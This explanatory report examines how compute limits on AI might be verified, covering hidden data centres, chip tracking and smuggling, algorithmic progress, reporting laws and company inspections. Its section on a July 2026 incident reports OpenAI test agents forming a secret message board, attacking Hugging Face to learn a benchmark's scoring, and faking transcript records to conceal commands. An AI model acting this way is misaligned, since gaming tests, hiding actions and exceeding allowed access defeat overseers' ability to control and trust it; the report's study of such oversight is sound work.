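Electricity records can point to data centres that look ordinary from above. Most shops and offices use much less power at night, while a data centre draws a high and steady load. So do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten report that American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. They also cite Pilz and Heim's estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. Inspectors could visit that many buildings, but the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centres above 0.1 megawatts.

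Only a utility or a government can supply these records, and in a country under suspicion both may be working for the operator. Satellites can photograph a site without the state's permission. Aircraft can take sharper pictures and view a building from the side, but a state can close its airspace to them. Thermal cameras also help show whether a known site is running, and Epoch AI has used them on drones in its own research.

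Trade records can reveal chips on their way to an undeclared site. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries may classify or value the same shipment differently. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government and corporate records. It identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchase by universities and research institutes.

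Financial records can help reveal undeclared data centres because the equipment is so expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, so even a 10-megawatt site would cost about $380 million. Spending on that scale leaves traces in a company's accounts. Analysts first assumed that Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025. This implied that Nvidia chips had become a smaller part of Meta's investment during an AI boom, so they raised the share to about 13%. A government with a secret budget would not publish the figures needed for this kind of check.

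Informants and whistleblowers can reveal a site that has no distinctive outward features. However, smaller sites employ fewer people, so informants become less useful at the same sizes as satellite images do. The sources are most useful in combination. For instance, a customs discrepancy might suggest that 10,000 chips are missing, and electricity records could then narrow down where to look.

### Tracking chips from the factory to the rack

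A verifier would have less searching to do if it never lost track of new chips. The United States has a practical reason to track them, because it restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these restrictions. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that the United States could introduce within about a year.

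Chips are easiest to track at the factory. Some chip manufacturers already have to send the bureau quarterly reports on certain customers. After leaving the factory, Nvidia's chips may pass through a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro, then one of a few large distributors, and then one of many small resellers. Nvidia and the server builders are legally responsible for a later diversion only if they had "knowledge" of it, though they are not allowed to avoid that knowledge by refusing to look.

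Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest a central register of serial numbers and owners. Current rules do not generally require exporters or buyers to keep a list of the chips at each site. The exception is a group of pre-approved foreign data centres, which must keep inventories and report twice a year. With a register, the bureau or an outside auditor could make several kinds of check:

| Check | How it works | Main weakness | Rated effectiveness |
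|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | Auditors follow a sample of chips through licences, invoices and delivery records | Papers can be false | Low |
| Site inspection | Inspectors compare serial numbers in the racks with the register | Expensive, and hosts can stage equipment | High |
| Video inspection | Auditors watch fixed cameras or direct staff who carry one | Hosts can fake the video | Medium |
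| Random return | The owner sends a named chip to a nearby US embassy or office within 24–48 hours | Owners can swap labels | High |
| Signal delay | Trusted servers time a chip's signed reply | Works only once the chip is installed and online | High |

The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgements, not test results. A recent criminal case suggests that "high" may be too generous a rating for site inspections. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, while the real machines were already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that the equipment works and to check the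 identity of everyone who receives them. Switching on a chip and having it produce a signed attestation would be a stronger but slower test.

The sampling arithmetic is the same for random returns as for inspections. If an owner had diverted a tenth of its chips, a request for 30 chips chosen at random would have about a 96% chance of including at least one it could not produce. The burden on honest owners should be small, since data centres already remove chips that fail. One American centre with 1,056 A100s and H100s replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

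Much of this depends on staff and money that the bureau lacks. The government has requested $450 million for it for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still not be enough. They propose giving much of the work to private auditors, but the bureau has no system for accrediting them.

These checks could support an international agreement, as the paper suggests. An American exporter can make inspections a condition of sale, but under an agreement China would have no such reason to send a chip to an American embassy, and its Huawei chips would not be in an American register. Two rival governments would probably need a shared register that both could audit, with factories in both countries reporting the chips they make.

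### Location from signal delay

The most automatic of these checks, as explained earlier, times a chip's signed reply to a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than about 300,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away:

*300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500*

Signals in real networks travel more slowly than light, so a chip is usually much closer to the server than the maximum distance calculated from its reply time. A late reply proves little, because the network may be busy. Using servers in several places can narrow down the chip's location.

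Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have demonstrated a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. The method can fail if someone manipulates the network, takes over a server or extracts the chip's key. More servers near high-risk countries and a register of expected locations would make false answers harder to sustain. The method also cannot locate chips in a warehouse or on a ship, which is when a smuggler could most easily divert them.

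The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill, would make the Commerce Department require location verification on exported advanced AI chips, without specifying which technique manufacturers should use. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald still describe it as a bill in their September paper.

### Who rents the chips

A chip can stay in its registered location while a customer in another country uses it. Some Chinese companies reportedly rent leading American chips in foreign data centres, which American export rules allowed as of early 2026, according to Epoch AI. As of July, those rules did not regulate cloud access directly, although the bureau could attach conditions to a chip export licence. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau wider powers.

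Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much compute each customer receives. A cloud company would apply the hardware formula from the first section to its allocation and billing records, and report each large customer's total FLOP twice a year. Billing records are good evidence of chip-hours because the company wants to be paid for them, but the company may have to assume a typical utilisation to calculate FLOP.

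Half-yearly reports would also come too late to stop a run that takes a month, though they could show afterwards that it had happened. A customer might also divide its work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

The totals are of little use unless the provider knows who its customers are. Exporters already collect basic documents, and Avellar and Grunewald want more thorough checks in high-risk cases, covering a buyer's owners, directors and subsidiaries. Auditors would then confirm that companies had made these checks. Auditors could also compare a customer's declared use with its line of business, but Avellar and Grunewald consider this a weak test, because a capable buyer can set up or acquire a company in a plausible line of business.

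### How many chips have leaked

Smuggling to China is the best available evidence of what happens when a government restricts chips without tracking them closely. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American controls by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000, and the rest is estimated undetected smuggling.

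The evidence varies in quality. The Super Micro indictment concerns at least $500 million and possibly $2.5 billion of servers, but prosecutors still have to prove their case. Epoch AI reports an allegation that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

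Smuggled chips are missing from American records, but the Chinese government may know where many of them are and could declare them under an agreement. American inspectors, however, would have no reliable total to compare with the declaration. Adding the median smuggling estimate to Koopmanschap and Barten's figure would give China about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Plan A, the joint American-Chinese scheme described earlier, could tolerate losing track of 1.5% of these, or about 27,000, but the uncertainty about smuggling alone is nearly 50 times as large.

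The leakage happened while the exporters had no central register and Nvidia was still developing its location checks, so it does not show that a proper tracking system would fail. Such a system could limit new losses, but it would not find the chips that had already disappeared.

### Training spread over several sites

Looking for large buildings works best if a large training run has to take place in one. An operator that could train a single model across ten 10-megawatt sites would have the computing power of a 100-megawatt site without building one. The obstacle is communication between the sites, which have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights.

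For the 500-billion-parameter model in the first section, a full set of 16-bit corrections takes up about a terabyte. Sending it over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second takes 80 seconds:

*(8 × 10^12 bits) / (10^11 bits per second) = 80 seconds*

Suppose the 26-day run consisted of 500,000 steps of about 4.5 seconds each. If the sites stopped to exchange corrections after every step, the run would take almost 19 times as long. If they stopped only once every 100 steps, it would take about 18% longer. Sites can reduce this delay by compressing the data or by computing while they send it. But exchanging corrections less often lets the copies of the model drift apart, so the operator may need more computation to reach the same result. Experiments are needed to measure how much more, and the amount may change with the size of the model.

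Koopmanschap and Barten list training with less communication among the trends that will make compute thresholds harder to enforce, but they do not estimate how much slower it is. Harack and colleagues assumed that the slowdown would become small. Epoch AI's public catalogue cannot settle the question, because it generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them, and images do not show whether distant sites are training the same model.

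Spreading a run across more sites also gives the verifier more chances to find one. If each of ten sites had an independent 30% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. That chance would be lower if the sites shared a design that satellites tend to miss. Finding one would expose only a tenth of the chips, but its network connections and purchase records could lead inspectors to the others.

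## How well compute still indicates what a model can do

Even if a verifier found every hidden site and counted every FLOP, it would know only how much computing a developer had done. Governments would limit compute because they expect more of it to produce more capable, and potentially more dangerous, models. This expectation has good statistical support for the largest models but is much less reliable for smaller ones, and the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling.

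### Training compute and test scores

When a developer keeps its methods the same and increases training compute, its models improve by a fairly predictable amount, a relationship researchers call a scaling law. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a broad test, MMLU-Pro. After allowing for the developer and release date, they found that ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, or a score of 90% to about 95%.

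*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, without using any information about compute. Capability on this scale still rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in training compute.

Compute is a poorer guide to what any single model can do. Across all 809 models, it explained only 32% of the differences in scores. Even among models from the same developer, the most efficient tenth got at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could therefore match a less efficient one from the same company trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

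Compute matters most at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the best model's score to compute at the start of their data, and 88% at the end. Each figure describes a single model, though, and the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues attributes more to better methods. On its scale, leading models improved by 0.55 units a year, of which about 0.3 could have come without any extra compute. Developers usually improved their methods and added compute at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

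### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same capability. The most widely used estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell nearly threefold each year. The 2025 study estimated a sixfold yearly fall, with a range from 1 to 50. The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a post by one of the researchers behind the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. For models from 2023 to 2025, Scher found a fall of 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged.

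These differences compound quickly:

*compute needed later = compute needed now / (yearly gain)^years*

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The last column assumes H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed in three years | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,100 |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 130 |
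| 16-fold | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 7 |

Even at the slowest rate of progress in the table, an operator could use a site about a ninth of the size that satellites can reliably find. At the fastest rate, it would need fewer than the 16 chips at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's controls begin. The calculation assumes that the operator has the best methods available and that progress stays steady for three years. It also covers only today's capabilities, and the strongest models at the end of that period would probably still take far more compute.

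### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from measuring different things. A government worried about the spread of an existing ability wants to know how soon others can reproduce it cheaply. Scher calls this catch-up. If the worry is that a secret project will overtake everyone, the government needs to know how much the strongest models would improve through better methods with compute fixed. Catch-up may be faster, because later developers know the goal is achievable and can train on the output of models that have already reached it.

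The studies also count different kinds of progress. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The 2025 study tries to exclude models that learned from a stronger model, because their compute is usually counted without the compute used to train the stronger one. Scher includes them, reasoning that developers will keep using existing models to train new ones.

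All the estimates rest on thin data. The 2025 study estimated the value of extra compute from 12 of Meta's Llama models. Two generations of Llama implied yearly gains of fourfold and fivefold, but another implied 20-fold, and the researchers could not explain why. Scher's results ranged from twofold at one capability level to about 30,000-fold at another, and the 60-fold average depends on subjective weights. A critic objected that two models that used unusually large amounts of compute were responsible for the result. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

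In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a researcher who contributed to some of the estimates guesses that the true gain is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. That range is too wide for an agreement to rely on the estimate safely.

Some of the measured gain may come from growth in compute itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. If many improvements work like this, much of what looks like steady invention comes from running a few good ideas at greater scale. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure relies on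 a very long extrapolation.

A treaty that limits compute might also slow algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which capability eventually stagnates if compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. But the paper also suggests that researchers under a long-term limit might develop methods that make much better use of small training runs, which would be the hardest for a verifier to detect.

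### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Since 2024, developers have put more compute into the stages after pre-training. One of these stages, reinforcement learning, has produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, it reported that the model's scores on a mathematics test rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking time per question.

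Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing extra inference with extra pre-training:

*equivalent training compute ≈ actual training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7*

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP if its operator spends 10,000 times as much compute on each answer. A model far below a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP could therefore match one well above it.

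With many methods, letting a model think longer eventually stops helping, although OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Longer thinking helps most with tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the model or its developer can check the answer. It is also expensive, because the operator pays for the extra compute on every question. A secret project with few chips could use it only for a small number of important tasks.

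One of Scher's comparisons shows how compute can move from training to use. A Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba outperformed a predecessor released about seven and a half months earlier, though it was trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. But the newer model generates reasoning before it answers, so it produces many more tokens and takes more compute to run. A verifier who counted only training compute would record the tenfold reduction and miss this increase.

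Developers can also use a model's longer thinking to train the next model. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The program searched thousands of possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network first suggested. DeepMind then trained the network to choose those moves without the search, and repeated the process. If the same approach worked for general reasoning, a developer could improve a model repeatedly without a large new pre-training run.

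Nobody outside the companies can say how far this shift has gone, because developers publish too little about their compute after pre-training. Epoch AI's article notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the more likely explanation.

### Distilled and copied models

A developer can train a model with much less compute by using distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. At the same ratio, a student of a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory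 Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the EU can also classify a model by its capabilities, which might close this loophole.

Distillation mainly spreads capabilities that already exist. If no developer has trained a model beyond a certain level, there is no stronger model to imitate. A limit on the largest training runs would therefore also restrict what other developers could distil, but it would not affect the strong models that companies had trained before the agreement.

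Anyone who obtains a model's weights can use the model without training it. Adapting it to a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to Ansari. Running it still requires chips. Ord argues that stolen or openly published weights become less valuable as models rely more on long thinking, because running them then costs more than training them. This would help a verifier who tracks chips, but the expense would matter little to a state that already has many.

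### How many copies run, and with what tools

A training threshold treats a model the same whether one copy is running or a million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run millions of copies at once. A hidden site too small to train such a model could still run a great many copies of a stolen one. At 10% utilisation, 10,000 H100s supply 10^18 FLOP per second. A 500-billion-parameter model needs about 10^12 FLOP for each token, so the site could generate a million tokens a second:

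*10^18 / 10^12 = 1,000,000*

If each copy ran at 50 tokens a second, 20,000 copies could run at the same time. They might write malicious software or carry out research around the clock without any training run for the verifier to find.

Access to a web browser, a programming environment or laboratory equipment also changes what a model can do, without changing the compute used to train it. Epoch AI cites a 2023 analysis by Davidson and others, which found that individual improvements made after initial training usually raised performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring every running copy of a model critical to many policy goals, but difficult because the verifier must know about all inference. The approach they consider most promising is to keep the model's weights from leaving a closely monitored data centre.

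### Fixed thresholds and early warning

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, then head of a research lab at the AI company Cohere, made an early case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She calls the thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and argues that governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. When the essay came out, no model in use met the criteria in a US executive order, which had set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. To Hooker, this suggested that governments were regulating a guess about future models instead of examining the harms of existing ones.

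Over time, fixed thresholds can also come to cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 will exceed 10^25. A regulator could therefore spend more and more time on models that are no longer exceptional and miss a smaller, more efficient model with the same abilities.

Supporters of thresholds reply that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Later data from Mertens and colleagues broadly support this. If the pattern holds, monitoring the largest training runs gives governments time to prepare before the same ability becomes cheap to develop.

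How long it takes smaller training runs to catch up depends on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a 10^24 FLOP run can reproduce the ability after about 4.2 years. At sixfold the delay is about 2.6 years, and at 16-fold about 1.7. Even the shortest delay would be useful for strengthening computer security or preparing vaccines, but it would be much too short for a halt that is supposed to last decades.

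This reply is therefore strongest for a notice agreement, which only has to reveal what is coming. It is weaker when an agreement relies on a threshold to prevent access to a dangerous ability. The reply also assumes that the developer of the largest model notices the danger and tells someone, and it doesn't help if a new method produces a dangerous ability in a small model first.

### What better rules would cost a verifier

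Governments could lower the threshold every year to match algorithmic progress, but they would first have to agree on a rate. After three years, a threshold that fell 16-fold a year would be about 150 times lower than one that fell threefold a year. Lower thresholds also cover more developers. In the projections for 2028, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP doubles the number of models covered. Koopmanschap and Barten think that chip tracking and monitored sites would still work at lower thresholds but would cost more. But hidden sites would become too small to find, and simpler chips would eventually be enough, which states might be able to make in secret factories.

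Even if monitoring is technically possible, its rising cost could end an agreement. In Gan's model of a pause, a country six months behind would at first need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, because its compute doubles every six months. Each side then has to monitor the other more intensively to deter cheating. In the main example, which is only illustrative, cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

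A more precise alternative is "effective compute", which multiplies the compute used by the efficiency of the method, so a run with a method four times as efficient would count four times as much. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, consider it highly promising. However, the verifier would need to measure the method's efficiency, which could require access to the developer's most valuable secrets.

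Governments could instead count all the compute that contributes to a model. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on generating training data with another model. No single part reaches 10^26, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does. To check this total, the verifier would need to know the purpose of each job and which older models helped to train the new one. Chip-hours and power readings cannot reveal either, so the verifier would have to rely much more on re-execution and detailed records.

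Counting the compute used to answer questions towards a threshold would be harder still because, as Ord notes, whether a model crossed it would then depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. One compromise is to cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, plus any above 10^24 whose later training lets it benefit from long thinking. This would catch some models that a simple threshold misses, but the verifier would have to judge which later training counts.

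Capability tests address the danger more directly than compute measurements do. Heim and Koessler treat them as a supplement to compute thresholds, which would identify the models to examine more closely. The verifier would need secure access to the right model, as well as evaluators who know how to bring out its abilities. A dangerous model could look harmless if it were tested with little thinking time or without the right tools. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such tests is at an early stage, so verifying many important properties may remain impossible even if the security problems are solved.

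Test results could also show when a threshold needs changing. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' single capability scale detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But it signalled an acceleration in 38% of simulations without one, so governments would need other evidence before acting on it. The method also needs published scores from many models. An operator that trained a model at a hidden site would not submit it for testing, so the verifier would still have to find the chips.

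## Reporting duties and outside inspectors at AI companies today

No international agreement gives outsiders the access to models and staff that capability tests require. But several governments have made AI companies report on their largest models, and in 2026 a few companies let outside researchers work in their offices. These are the closest things so far to inspections of frontier AI. But the companies were cooperating with regulators whose markets they want to stay in, or with researchers they had invited, so the cases are little guide to what a state would show a rival.

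### Reporting the size of a training run

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. An operator who planned the 26-day run in the earlier example would therefore have to report it by about the halfway point.

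The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and fine a developer that withholds them or gives misleading answers. It can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers concern the model and its documentation, and the act sets up no routine for counting chips or reading power meters.

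American rules have used a threshold ten times as high:

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Report training runs and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
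| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the state | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

California's threshold counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run, so it includes some that a limit on pre-training alone would miss. Both state laws place their heaviest duties on the largest companies.

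All these rules start from the developer's own estimate of its compute. In April 2026, Ansari compared the European, American and British approaches and found that none included an independent technical way to verify the reported figure. The three governments also could not confirm that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. Britain has no threshold, and its AI Security Institute tests new models by agreement with the developers. The two state laws also leave each developer to work out whether its model is large enough to be covered.

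Honest mistakes could matter near a threshold. The 9 × 10^25 FLOP run in the first section is nine times the European threshold but 10% below the American one. The two standard ways of calculating compute can differ by a factor of two, so a developer could reasonably place such a run above or below the American threshold.

The US executive order also required operators to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, if the network inside them was fast enough. That is the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, the size of the example cluster. Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can administer compute reporting, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to mislead. The order lasted only about 15 months, which is a short time to test even how well governments can administer reporting.

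A regulator could begin checking without new devices. Ansari rates the cloud billing records described earlier as ready to use now, although they don't cover chips that a developer runs in its own buildings.

### What Chinese regulators can inspect

Chinese officials have a more direct right to examine how a company trained its model. Poe Zhao, a Chinese technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the country's Interim Measures for generative AI services cover how companies handle and label training data. Regulators can inspect the data and the algorithms. A company may also have to complete a security assessment and file its service with the authorities before launch.

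These duties apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public in mainland China. They can therefore cover a modest chatbot but would seem to exclude a far larger model that a company uses only for its own research. Zhao adds that releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service. A compute threshold, by contrast, covers a large model whether or not anyone outside the company can use it.

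China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 has a wider scope and includes risks such as models that deceive their evaluators or improve themselves. It recommends that developers validate safety during training. But it is guidance and gives no outside evaluator an enforceable right to stay inside a company while it develops a model.

The Chinese measures show that a government can claim access to training data and algorithms, which companies elsewhere guard as trade secrets. Zhao describes what the rules permit, which is weaker evidence than a record of what inspectors examined and found. The access belongs to the Chinese state, so under an agreement with the United States, an American verifier would have to trust the Chinese regulator's findings or obtain similar access itself.

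### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented case of outsiders examining an AI company's records followed an accident in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark set up a secret message board, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI then invited METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the process in enough detail to judge how well it worked as an inspection.

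Three people did the work, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the models had, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The investigators expected to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits.

The extra visits gave the investigators much more evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts. The investigators also received a copy of the board, with more than 70,000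 messages and files, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

They then tested whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. By the sampling formula used earlier, if agents missing from the set had sent 1% of the messages, a sample of 100 would have had a 63% chance of including at least one of their messages. A verifier could compare a data centre's job records with its network logs in the same way. But both sets of records at OpenAI came from the company's own systems, and a dishonest company could have removed the same agents from both.

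Some of the evidence was also unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked part of the record so that the agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases that METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read. The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, with free access worth about $400,000. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR reports that its AI assistants made errors that took time to notice, and it could not rule out that they had lied. Anyone who inspects a large AI project may face this problem, and an inspector from a rival state could hardly rely on the operator's own model to read the evidence.

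### What the investigators could not examine

Before the investigation, METR had published its view of what a thorough inquiry into such an incident would require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the main requirements, which can be set against the access that OpenAI gave:

| What a thorough inquiry needs | What the investigators had |
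|---|---|
| Running every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts, or a way to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was outside the agreed scope |

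The main model was a research system that OpenAI did not intend to release. Rules that apply only to services offered to the public might not cover such a model.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Those dates excluded earlier message boards, which agents had used in training since May, and a break-in at OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. They could ask for more data but could not search the company's systems themselves.

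OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says that, apart from the cuts it describes in the text, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It also admits that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

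One reader made a similar complaint in the comments on the report's version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. The reader blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted companies to allow the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, with a law requiring it if necessary.

METR had no power to impose consequences, but a state government has some. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state still has to prove these allegations, but a court can order a company to produce records that the company would not give to an inspector it had invited.

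### From visits to permanent desks

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models. That assessment covered four weeks. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement, in which an embedded evaluator would have access like an employee's while a model was in development and could test whether the model had reached agreed levels of danger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

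On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a broader but weaker promise, the White House Accord. Its full text appears in the AI newsletter thezvi. Each company should:

- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- give an internal team the job of checking that the monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
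- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the results and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord does not mention compute or specify who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, or how much the public will learn. When a reporter asked whether it was binding, President Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding, yeah." The newsletter predicts that the companies will comply anyway, because the steps are basic and obviously worthwhile. It gives more weight to the companies' agreement to meet regularly to set safety standards, because they might otherwise have avoided such meetings for fear of competition law.

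Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out its pledge. Its first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

The arrangement with METR avoids that problem because METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its conclusions without approval,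 and Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design.

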